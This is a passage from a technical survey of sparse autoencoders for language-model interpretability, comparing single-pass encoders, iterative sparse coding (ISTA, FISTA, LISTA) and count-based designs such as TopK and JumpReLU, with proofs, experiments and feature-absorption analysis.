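$$a^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a^{(t)} + \eta\, D^\top\big(x - Da^{(t)}\big) - \eta\lambda\Big).$$

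The vector $D^\top(x - Da^{(t)})$ lists each atom's overlap with the current reconstruction error. An atom's coefficient grows if this overlap is above $\lambda$ and shrinks, stopping at zero, if it is below. The code therefore stops changing only at a minimum of the L1-penalised objective. The steps converge if the step size $\eta$ is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$.

Starting from the zero code, the first step gives

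$$a^{(1)} = \eta\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(D^\top x - \lambda\big).$$

Apart from the factor $\eta$, this is a ReLU encoder whose weight matrix is the transpose of the dictionary and whose biases all equal $-\lambda$. Cunningham and colleagues used autoencoders with weights tied in this way, but with learned biases.

If the atoms are perpendicular, $\eta$ can be 1 and the first step is already the optimum. Later steps matter when atoms overlap, because atom $i$ then responds to

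$$\langle d_i, x\rangle - \sum_j a^{(t)}_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle,$$

its overlap with the input minus the part that the current code already explains. A single pass from zero uses only the first term.

Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.6 and $x$ contains only the first feature, at strength 2. Their overlaps with $x$ are 2 and 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a tied encoder with biases of −0.5 returns $(1.5, 0.7)$, so it activates the second feature even though $x$ does not contain it. ISTA with $\eta = 0.5$ proceeds as follows.

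| Step | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 0 |

Both atoms become active at first, because the zero code reconstructs none of the input. As atom 1's activation grows, it accounts for more of atom 2's overlap with the input, and atom 2's activation returns to zero. Researchers call this explaining away.

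### Faster steps and learned steps

ISTA can be slow. FISTA, a variant Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum by starting each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. Its excess loss after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the usual number of steps at 100 to 300. For O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary, with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, one step takes about 26 million multiplications and one encoder pass takes 13 million, so a hundred steps take about as many multiplications as 200 encoder passes.

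Gregor and LeCun proposed a compromise in 2010. Their learned version of ISTA, LISTA, runs a small fixed number of steps but learns the numbers in them. With non-negative codes, step $t$ is

$$a^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(V_t\, a^{(t)} + B_t\, x - \theta_t\big).$$

Setting $V_t = I - \eta D^\top D$, $B_t = \eta D^\top$ and every entry of $\theta_t$ to $\eta\lambda$ recovers ISTA. LISTA instead trains all three by gradient descent, separately for each step, so that the steps suit the training inputs. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 learned steps can match the quality of more than 100 ordinary ones.

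LISTA is still an amortised encoder, but its matrix $V_t$ lets active atoms suppress or support one another, which a single pass cannot do. The matrix has one entry for every pair of atoms, so with 16,896 atoms it has 285 million entries per step, about 22 times as many as the encoder of an ordinary autoencoder.

### Why a single pass cannot recover every sparse code

An ordinary encoder does not have to use the atoms themselves as its weights. In the two-atom example, it could make its second row perpendicular to the first atom, so that the first atom never activates the second feature. But a row can be perpendicular to all the other atoms and still respond to its own only if its own atom is not a linear combination of them, and an overcomplete dictionary always has some atoms that are.

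O'Neill and colleagues prove that no linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every true code correctly if the codes can have any support of up to $K$ atoms, with $K$ at least 2, and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. This holds even when another method could recover every code from the same dictionary.

The proof compares one encoder unit's value before the ReLU across different inputs. For a unit with weight row $w_i$ and bias $c_i$, this value on an input with code $a$ is $\sum_j \langle w_i, d_j\rangle a_j + c_i$.

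1. If feature $i$ is active alone at strength $s$, the reading must be $s$.
2. If feature $j$ becomes active as well, the reading must still be $s$, because the strength of feature $i$ has not changed. Therefore $\langle w_i, d_j\rangle = 0$ for every other feature $j$.
3. If only feature $j$ is active, the reading is now just $c_i$, which must be zero or negative for the ReLU to return zero. The reading of $s$ in the first step must then come from feature $i$ itself, so $\langle w_i, d_i\rangle$ is positive.
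4. The $n \times n$ matrix $WD$ therefore has positive entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is $n$. But $D$ maps codes into only $d$ dimensions, so the rank of $WD$ is at most $d$, which is less than $n$.

O'Neill and colleagues omit biases from their proof but note that it extends to them. In the version above, the bias contributes equally to the two readings compared in the second step, so it cannot help. The ReLU cannot help either. It can remove a false reading from an inactive unit, but it leaves the error in an active unit's reading unchanged.

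They illustrate the theorem with three sources in two dimensions, at most two of them active. If the three atoms point 120 degrees apart, as in Cui and colleagues' example, they divide the plane into three wedges, and a vector inside a wedge is a non-negative combination of the two atoms at its edges. Each $x$ therefore has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active atoms, and basis pursuit finds it.

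A single pass cannot get even the supports right. Feature 1 is active in two of the three wedges, which together span 240 degrees, but a ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line. For the code $(1, 0.4, 0)$, tied weights without biases give readings of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the encoder misses the second feature. Another ISTA step would recover it. Once atom 1 is active at 0.8, it accounts for −0.4 of atom 2's reading, so atom 2 has an overlap of 0.3 with the remaining error.

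If only one feature is active at a time, the same encoder recovers its strength exactly. The active feature produces a value equal to its strength in its own unit and negative values in the other two units, which the ReLU sets to zero. The theorem therefore holds only when $K$ is at least 2.

It also sets a high standard by requiring the encoder to return the exact strengths, which the lasso would also fail to do because of shrinkage. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* by Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) contains a related result with a different standard. They assume that each feature is either present or absent and that the activation vector contains Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no single unit can compute the exact probability that the feature is present, whatever function it applies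 to its linear reading. The evidence for one feature depends on how well the other explains the input, and one linear reading cannot carry both pieces of information. This holds even when there are no more atoms than dimensions. But the error in the probability may be too small to matter, and the proposition does not quantify it.

### Typical inputs are easier than the worst ones

O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are consistent with local proofs such as that of Rangamani and colleagues, in which a single ReLU pass activates the right atoms with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem requires one encoder to return every sparse code exactly, while the local theorems assume random codes, allow a small chance of failure and often accept approximate answers.

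In Rangamani and colleagues' theorem, the bias cancels the interference but also lowers every active unit's output, so the support is right but the strengths are wrong. If strengths vary uniformly between 1 and 10, as in their simulations, the theorem limits the chance of misjudging whether an atom is active to about two in a trillion with 36 active features. However, dictionaries as overcomplete as the GPT-2 one are too coherent to meet the theorem's conditions for that many features.

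A rough calculation illustrates what one pass loses at that size. Suppose the encoder uses the true dictionary, which is random, and 36 of the 16,896 features are active at strength 1. The interference at each unit then has a typical size of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.75, the encoder would miss about four of the 36 active features and activate about four false ones. A threshold of 0.5 would catch nearly all the active features but also activate about 175 false ones. Basis pursuit would almost always recover the code exactly.

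Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a bound by Garg and colleagues that shows a similar limit for linear readings. Reading any feature linearly with a small error, whichever others are active, requires the number of dimensions to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. For a million features with 100 active, they put this at about 20,000 dimensions, whereas L1 needs about 1,300. A ReLU encoder can do somewhat better than a linear reading because it removes small false readings, but doing so introduces a bias.

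### Optimising the codes after training

One remedy is to keep the trained dictionary and replace the encoder with an optimisation algorithm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in its 2024 *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* and called it inference-time optimisation. The team used gradient pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time and readjusts the strengths as it goes, and compared it with two simpler repairs. One kept the atoms with the largest encoder outputs and optimised only their strengths, and the other rescaled the encoder's outputs to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than both, so it probably selected better atoms as well as better strengths.

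Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, removed the trained encoder. Their dictionary consists of activation vectors taken from the language model. They build it by repeatedly adding the activations that a greedy search reconstructs worst from the vectors already in the dictionary.

O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders where the true features were known. They generated inputs from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active at a time, and compared four methods:

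- a standard encoder with a single pass
- an encoder with a hidden layer, known as a multilayer perceptron
- a standard autoencoder whose codes they optimised further for each input
- sparse coding, which optimises the codes throughout training

They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned feature with a true one and averages the absolute correlations between the paired features' strengths. A score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale.

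| Known in advance | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | hidden layer about 0.1 above the standard encoder |
| The true dictionary | hidden layer nearly 10% above the standard encoder, per-input optimisation highest |
| Neither | standard encoder, hidden layer and optimised codes about equal, sparse coding over 10% higher |

In the first setting, the standard encoder fell short, as the theorem predicts, even though it learned directly from the right answers. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. Optimising each code helped most when the true dictionary was known, and hardly helped when done after the autoencoder had learned its own dictionary. Sparse coding learned a better dictionary than the standard autoencoder, by about 10%, and so did the autoencoder with a hidden layer.

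The size of these gaps depends on an unusually hard test. O'Neill and colleagues drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. L1 needs about 7.9 dimensions for these codes according to the phase-transition formula, and the experiment had eight, so L1 itself would often fail. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative strengths, so its MCC would be only about 0.73 even if it returned every positive strength correctly. The methods also had only 1,024 training inputs in the setting where nothing was known in advance. The ranking still held across many other sizes, and sparse coding led by the most where theory predicts that recovery is possible.

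When some features were much more common and stronger than others, as seems likely in language models, sparse coding still scored highest, but by a smaller margin. All the methods also did worse, with an MCC of 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.8.

### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models with dictionaries of the same size on GPT-2 Small activation vectors from 406 million tokens. For per-input optimisation, they ran 100 steps per batch of the locally competitive algorithm, in which active atoms suppress overlapping ones, much as in ISTA.

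The interpretability test used 500 atoms from each model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote a short explanation of each atom, and a second copy used the explanation to predict which texts activate the atom. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these predictions.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active atoms | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.061 | 35.66 | 11% | about 0.6 |
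| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.13 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Per-input optimisation | 0.070 | 18.56 | none | about 0.6 |

Optimising every code did not beat the standard autoencoder on reconstruction or interpretability. But it used about half as many active atoms, which normally increases the error, so the reconstruction figures are not a fair comparison. The count of 18.56 active atoms also depends on a cutoff, because none of the strengths was exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below $10^{-5}$. They say they had not tuned the algorithm for an experiment of this size, and they attribute its low interpretability to poor training.

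The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error and fewer active atoms than the standard encoder, and its atoms were much easier to explain, as measured by F1 score. Bricken and colleagues had worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the language model itself cannot recover. The F1 scores do not show whether this happens, because an atom can be easy to explain even if the language model does not use it. They are evidence against the simpler worry that stronger encoders give less interpretable atoms.

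All three models learned their own dictionaries, so the experiment cannot separate better codes from better atoms.

### Better inference on a poor dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. Their features have strengths between 0 and 1. In a typical setting, a random matrix mixes 100 features, 10 of them active, into 47 dimensions. L1 needs only about 27 dimensions for non-negative codes of this kind, or 33 if it also allows negative strengths, so this problem is much easier than O'Neill and colleagues' main one.

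They also tested the methods on new combinations of features. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with features from the second half. An encoder may learn which features usually occur together and use this as a shortcut, whereas an algorithm that solves for each input from scratch cannot.

The paper's upper limit is FISTA run with the true dictionary, which it calls the oracle. The oracle was almost perfect for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. The paper gives two different lower bounds for the oracle's MCC, 0.95 in the section on scaling and 0.83 in the conclusion. The first may refer to familiar combinations and the second to new ones, but the paper does not explain the difference. Either figure is far above the MCC of the autoencoders, which levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 however many dimensions were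 available.

More training data did not help the autoencoders much. With 100 features, ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the number of training inputs rose from 100 to 100,000. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary, went from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault by keeping each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. They started FISTA from the zero code in one version and from the encoder's output in the other. Both versions gave the same codes after 100 steps, as they should for a convex problem.

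| How the codes were found | Dictionary | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | from the autoencoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA, either start | from the autoencoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA | from classical learning, with few features | about 0.75–0.95 |
| FISTA | true | at least 0.83 or 0.95 |

They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The learned atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between a learned atom and its true counterpart was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Refitting the strengths of the atoms the encoder had activated made the codes worse, because most of those atoms were wrong. A TopK autoencoder activated the right number of atoms, about 10, but only 3% of them were correct.

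The detailed results from Barin-Pacela and colleagues vary more than this conclusion suggests. A stronger penalty in FISTA raised the MCC on a frozen ReLU dictionary with 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4. They also report that replacing the encoder consistently improved the autoencoders' results, especially on new combinations. Even with better inference, most of the gap to the oracle remained.

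TopK with 100 features was one clear exception. Its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87. In the test with varying amounts of data, TopK's own encoder stayed below or close to half that MCC at the same size. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder was the main problem here, because the dictionary was already good.

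The ReLU autoencoders may have learned poor dictionaries simply because their L1 penalty was too weak. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained them with a coefficient of 0.0001, a thousandth of the 0.1 they used in FISTA. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders (JumpReLU units output zero unless their input exceeds a learned threshold) activated about 90% of their atoms on a typical input, although only 10 features were present. When an autoencoder uses nearly all its atoms, training does little to align them with the true features, since many other dictionaries reconstruct the inputs equally well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a wide range of penalties for FISTA on the finished dictionaries, but they did not retrain the autoencoders with a stronger penalty, so the experiment does not show how good an L1-trained dictionary could be.

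### Dictionary learning with thousands of features

Classical dictionary learning also performed worse when Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the number of features. With up to 500 features, it was more accurate on new combinations than a linear classifier trained directly on the activation vectors (92% against 83%). But its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and with 5,000 its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The oracle still worked at these sizes, so the codes were recoverable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore call scalable dictionary learning the key open problem.

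A shortage of data could explain much of the collapse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training inputs throughout this experiment. With 10 active features per input, each feature appears in an average of ten inputs when there are 5,000 features, and in five when there are 10,000. In the smaller experiment with 100 features, the MCC was about 0.5 with 100 inputs, which also gave each feature about ten appearances. It rose to 0.98 only when each feature appeared about a hundred times. Giving 10,000 features that many appearances would take 100,000 inputs. Geng and colleagues' simulations needed about $5n\log n$ inputs, which would be about 460,000 for 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features, so they did not test whether more inputs would prevent the collapse.

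Computing time may be a more lasting obstacle. With up to 1,000 features, classical dictionary learning took about as long as training an autoencoder, but with more features it took up to 6,000 seconds. Starting from an autoencoder's dictionary can save time. With 100 features, classical learning reached an MCC of 0.94 in five rounds when it started from a TopK dictionary, compared with about 50 from a random start. With 5,000 features, neither start led to a good dictionary.

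### Small gains on language models

On language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues had to test the methods indirectly. They trained a simple classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography, and measured its accuracy on new texts.

| Model | Atoms | Classical dictionary learning | Autoencoder | Raw activation vectors |
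|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, classical learning beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activation vectors on six. On Pythia-70M, its lead of 0.17 points is about as large as the variation in the raw-activation result over three training runs.

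The gains over raw activations are too small to matter much in practice, and the comparison with autoencoders is flawed because, as in the GPT-2 experiment, each method learned its own dictionary. The Pythia experiment also used only 50,000 training tokens, compared with the hundreds of millions in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. The texts included no combinations of concepts deliberately withheld from training, so the experiment did not test the case where per-input optimisation should help most. It did show that optimising every code is feasible with 16,384 atoms.

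### Encoder or dictionary?

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise the encoder and Barin-Pacela and colleagues emphasise the dictionary, but their synthetic results largely agree. O'Neill and colleagues found that optimising the codes helped when the dictionary was correct but made almost no difference with the dictionary the autoencoder had learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same with more features. Even perfect inference cannot find a feature that has no matching atom, so the encoder's limits show only when the dictionary is good. Replacing the encoder of a poorly trained autoencoder is therefore unlikely to help much.

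The encoder can still harm the dictionary during training, because each update to the dictionary depends on the current codes. If the encoder activates atom 2 whenever feature 1 is present, gradient descent adjusts atom 2 to help reconstruct feature 1, which can pull that atom away from its own feature. Better inference on the frozen dictionary cannot undo any such damage. In O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic test, the two methods with better inference during training also learned better dictionaries, even though all the decoders were linear. This suggests that the single pass is partly responsible for the poor atoms, although the methods also differed in other ways.

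Barin-Pacela and colleagues found direct evidence that amortisation itself can fail on new combinations of features. They trained autoencoders on three features in two dimensions, with one pair of features never active together. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made recovery almost perfect on the pairs seen in training, but it failed completely on the withheld pair because the encoder assigned every input to one of the familiar pairs. A more powerful encoder can therefore close the gap on familiar inputs without learning the general rule. Sparse coding recovered all three features on the withheld pair too, apart from their scale.

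Vafaii and colleagues argue for improving inference and dictionary learning together. Their method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with repeated steps that estimate the probability that each feature is present, with active features explaining away overlapping ones. It also corrects the dictionary updates so that rare features are learned as fast as common ones. On activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, it outperformed several autoencoders at detecting concepts with single features and at changing one concept without affecting others. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, while the autoencoders mostly levelled off. With the largest dictionary, it matched published autoencoders on concept detection after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for the autoencoders.

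BeFOND's results on Gemma do not measure what is lost by using a single encoder pass, because BeFOND changes the inference, the learning rule and the kind of code at once, and it has no L1 penalty. In synthetic tests, Vafaii and colleagues isolated the interactions between features and found that these mattered more as superposition increased. They also note that earlier attempts at iterative inference on language models gave mixed results. A cleaner test would be to train two L1 dictionaries on the same language-model data, one with a single-pass encoder and one with FISTA, and then compute codes for each dictionary with both methods.

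## What changes when the count is controlled directly

Several kinds of sparse autoencoder limit or penalise the number of active atoms instead of the sum of their strengths. They help show which of the faults described so far come from L1. A fault that disappears when the count replaces L1, at the same average number of active atoms, was probably caused by L1, while one that remains is caused by the demand for sparse codes or something else the designs share, such as the single encoder pass.

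### Ways round the missing gradient

A TopK autoencoder fixes L0 in its encoder, so it does not need the count to have a useful slope, which it lacks. The encoder computes a reading for every atom, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the readings $(2.1, 0.3, 1.4, 0.9)$ become the code $(2.1, 0, 1.4, 0)$. The loss is just the squared reconstruction error, because L0 needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues adopted this design from 2013 work by Makhzani and Frey.

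An atom outside the top $k$ gets no gradient from that input, so an atom that never ranks high enough stops learning. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of atoms in large autoencoders could die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and added a loss term that trains dead atoms to model the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million atoms in their largest autoencoder were dead.

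TopK gives every input the same number of active atoms. BatchTopK relaxes this during training by keeping the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so one input can use more atoms than another. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the ranking, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *Sparse but Wrong*.

JumpReLU gives each atom its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \;\text{ if } z > \theta, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise}.$$

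The loss includes $\lambda$ times the number of active atoms, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes how a straight-through estimator makes this trainable. The autoencoder computes its output with the true step at the threshold $\theta$, but training uses a substitute for the step's derivative. The substitute makes sense because the average count over many inputs has a slope with respect to $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ a little switches the atom off on inputs whose readings were just above it. If 8 out of 4,000 readings fall within a window of width 0.01 around $\theta$, their density there is about $8/(4{,}000 \times 0.01) = 0.2$. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 would lower the atom's average count by about 0.02.

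The Gated autoencoders of Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but use it only to choose the support. Each atom has one encoder row $w$ and two biases. Leaving out the decoder offset, the atom is active if $\langle w, x\rangle + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$, and its strength is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r}\langle w, x\rangle + b_{\text{mag}}\big),$$

where $r$ is a learned scaling parameter. The on-off gate passes no gradient, so the L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's reading. An additional loss term requires those readings to reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder, which trains the gate to detect useful features. L1 still shrinks the gate readings, but they do not appear in the final code.

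With a shared encoder row, this is equivalent to a JumpReLU with threshold $b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\text{gate}}$. For example, if $r = 0$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0$, the threshold is 1, so an overlap of 1.5 passes and gives a strength of 1.5. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would give 0.5.

A smoothed count replaces the step with a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, such as $\tanh(a)$. The slope of $\tanh(a)$ is 0.99 at $a = 0.1$ but only 0.01 at $a = 3$, so the penalty pushes weak activations towards zero and leaves strong ones almost unchanged. However, unlike the L1 norm, this penalty is not convex.

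*AbsTopK* (2025) relates these designs to optimisation through proximal operators. The proximal operator of a penalty takes a list of readings and returns the code that minimises half the squared distance to them plus the penalty. For L1 it is soft thresholding, and for the count it is hard thresholding, which JumpReLU applies to positive readings. TopK corresponds to a strict limit on the count. *AbsTopK* uses this connection to explain why JumpReLU and TopK perform better. The connection explains why they avoid shrinkage, but better thresholding of the readings does not guarantee better atoms.

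### Comparisons with L1

At a given number of active atoms, Gao and colleagues' TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms reconstructed activation vectors better than L1-trained ReLU autoencoders and about as well as Gated ones. At 128 active atoms, the advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK also disturbed the language model's predictions less when the reconstruction replaced the original vector, and this advantage was larger than its advantage in squared error. Only TopK can set the number of active atoms exactly, so Gao and colleagues interpolated the results for the other designs.

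"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also tested for known concepts, using 61 classification tasks such as identifying a text's language. Each task was scored using the single atom whose reading best predicted the answer. TopK generally scored better than ReLU on these tasks, as it had on reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active features as L1 autoencoders for comparable fidelity. They had given the L1 autoencoders 50% more features to equalise training compute, so the comparison if anything favoured L1. But in a small double-blind study, expert raters found features from the two kinds of autoencoder similarly interpretable, and the researchers could not establish that either was better.

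Informal experiments with smoothed counts are harder to interpret. The GPT-2 autoencoders from *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* had 24,576 atoms. One of them compares with an L1 reference as follows.

| Training penalty | Active atoms | Mean squared error | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Smoothed count, plus a penalty on rare atoms | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |

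The error was about 30% lower with slightly fewer active atoms. But without the penalty on rare atoms, at least half the atoms often died and the error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone. So part of the improvement comes from keeping atoms alive. The smoothed count probably also helps, because L1 did worse even with the same penalty on rare atoms.

An exploratory experiment on OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, used a measure closer to interpretability. It counted how many of 180 facts about the board, such as whether a given square is empty, the autoencoder's atoms could identify. An atom counted as identifying a fact if it ranked a random board where the fact was true above a random board where it was false more than 90% of the time.

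| Sparsity method | Good board classifiers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| L1 | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Smoothed count | 38 |
| Leaky TopK | 45 |

These figures are weak evidence for controlling the count. An earlier L1 run by another researcher had found 33 classifiers, almost as many as TopK. Leaky TopK, which gave the best result, scales activations outside the top k down to at most 0.5 instead of setting them to zero, so its codes were not strictly sparse. In the smoothed-count autoencoder, about a third of the activations were above 1. The experimenter had also chosen settings partly by intuition and did not consider the results strong evidence for abandoning L1.

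A benchmark with known features can test the learned atoms more directly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates activation vectors from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and many can occur only with a more general parent feature. The benchmark trains dictionaries of 4,096 atoms at L0 values from 15 to 45, and adjusts the L1 coefficient automatically so that L1 autoencoders reach the same L0 as the others.

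Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input independently, learned the best atoms but reconstructed the input poorly. Ordinary BatchTopK also controls the count, so Matryoshka's advantage over it must come from the nested training. Matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time, improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between features, without learning the true features. No design was perfect, even though every activation vector was constructed as a sum of feature directions.

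In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art and nearly equivalent. L1 is now more common as a baseline. L1 still does some things that a count does not, so these judgements don't mean that controlling the count is a complete solution.

### Where L1 still helps

An L1 autoencoder can use three atoms for a comma and sixty for a word with many associations, whereas TopK uses the same number for both. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also let the number vary, so this is an argument against TopK rather than for L1.

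Unlike those alternatives, L1-trained ReLU codes are also continuous, so a small change in $x$ changes each strength only slightly. In a TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$, readings of 1.00 and 0.99 activate only the first atom, but changing either reading by 0.02 can switch the activation to the second. A JumpReLU activation jumps from zero to $\theta$. JumpReLU also requires tuning, as L1 does, because its penalty coefficient controls L0 only indirectly.

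The best recent evidence for L1 is about how consistently training finds the same atoms. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models whose activation vectors contain a few enormous values. In the middle layers of these models, one direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same data from different random starts and ranked the atoms by how much removing each one harmed the language model's predictions. They counted an atom as shared if another run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

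| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

Of the 50 most important atoms on GPT-2, almost none recurred with TopK, while all of them recurred with L1.

Delisle and Tan's explanation is that the TopK loss doesn't favor one atom along the dominant direction $u$ over several tilted ones. For $x = 10u$, replacing a single atom along $u$ with two atoms on opposite sides of it, each 60 degrees away, raises the L1 norm from 10 to 20. But a TopK autoencoder with 64 active atoms has the same loss either way, so each run can settle on a different set of tilted atoms. The components of these atoms perpendicular to $u$ cancel, and removing one atom upsets this balance, which makes that atom look important.

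To test this, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2. The share of important atoms that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active atoms fell only from 64 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction hardly changed. So an L1 penalty can favor one code over another when both are equally sparse and accurate, which a count cannot do.

Agreement between runs does not prove that the atoms are correct. The L1 penalty also increased the number of atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction from 65 to 1,307 per run, so it did not produce one clean atom for that direction. As another remedy, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it in the output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the important atoms then recurred across runs without any L1 penalty.

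### When a child feature absorbs its parent

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular features of length 1, and suppose that the child $c$ occurs only together with its parent $p$, as Arabic poetry does with Arabic script. Now replace atom $c$ in the true dictionary with the mixture

$$m = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt 2}.$$

| Input | True dictionary | L0 | L1 | Mixed dictionary | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
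| $p$ | $p$ at 1 | 1 | 1 | $p$ at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p + c$ | $p$ at 1, $c$ at 1 | 2 | 2 | $m$ at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Merging a parent feature into its child's atom lowers both L0 and L1 without changing the reconstruction, as with the combined atoms for "the" in a physics text, so minimising either one favours the wrong dictionary. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the parent's own atom stays at zero whenever the child is present.

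A single encoder pass can produce these codes. An encoder with rows $p - c$ and $\sqrt2\,c$ outputs 1 and 0 for the input $p$, and 0 and 1.41 for $p + c$. Better inference would not help, because the mixed codes already have the lowest loss for that dictionary.

A toy experiment with L1 autoencoders closely matched this calculation. It used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and four atoms. One feature, the parent, was present on 25% of inputs. Another, the child, was present on 5%, always together with the parent. The trained autoencoder activated the parent's atom at 0.99 when the parent was present alone. When both were present, the parent's atom was inactive and the child's activated at 1.42. When all four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them.

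The same absorption appears in language models, even when training penalises the count. One atom in Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU autoencoders from Google DeepMind, seems to detect tokens starting with S but does not fire on a few, such as "short".

The two penalties differ when the child sometimes appears alone. The mixed dictionary cannot reconstruct those inputs exactly, because a non-negative code cannot subtract $p$ from $m$. The table assumes that both features have strength 1, every code is optimal, and $\lambda$ is set separately for each penalty so that an isolated feature has the same threshold under both. It gives the share of inputs containing $c$ that must also contain $p$ before the mixed dictionary has a lower penalised loss than the true one.

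| Activation threshold | L1 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 67% |

At a threshold of 0.1, merging the two activations saves about 0.054 under L1 but only 0.005 under the count. Replacing L1 therefore reduces the incentive to absorb a parent that is usually present, but not one that is always present. A stronger penalty increases absorption in both columns. In the toy experiment, when the parent accompanied the child 95% of the time, an L1 autoencoder showed only slight absorption until the penalty was quadrupled.

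TopK has no sparsity penalty, so absorption lowers its loss only when an input contains more than $k$ features. Merging $p$ and $c$ then frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. If inputs contain at most $k$ features, the true and mixed dictionaries have the same loss, so training does not favor the true one.

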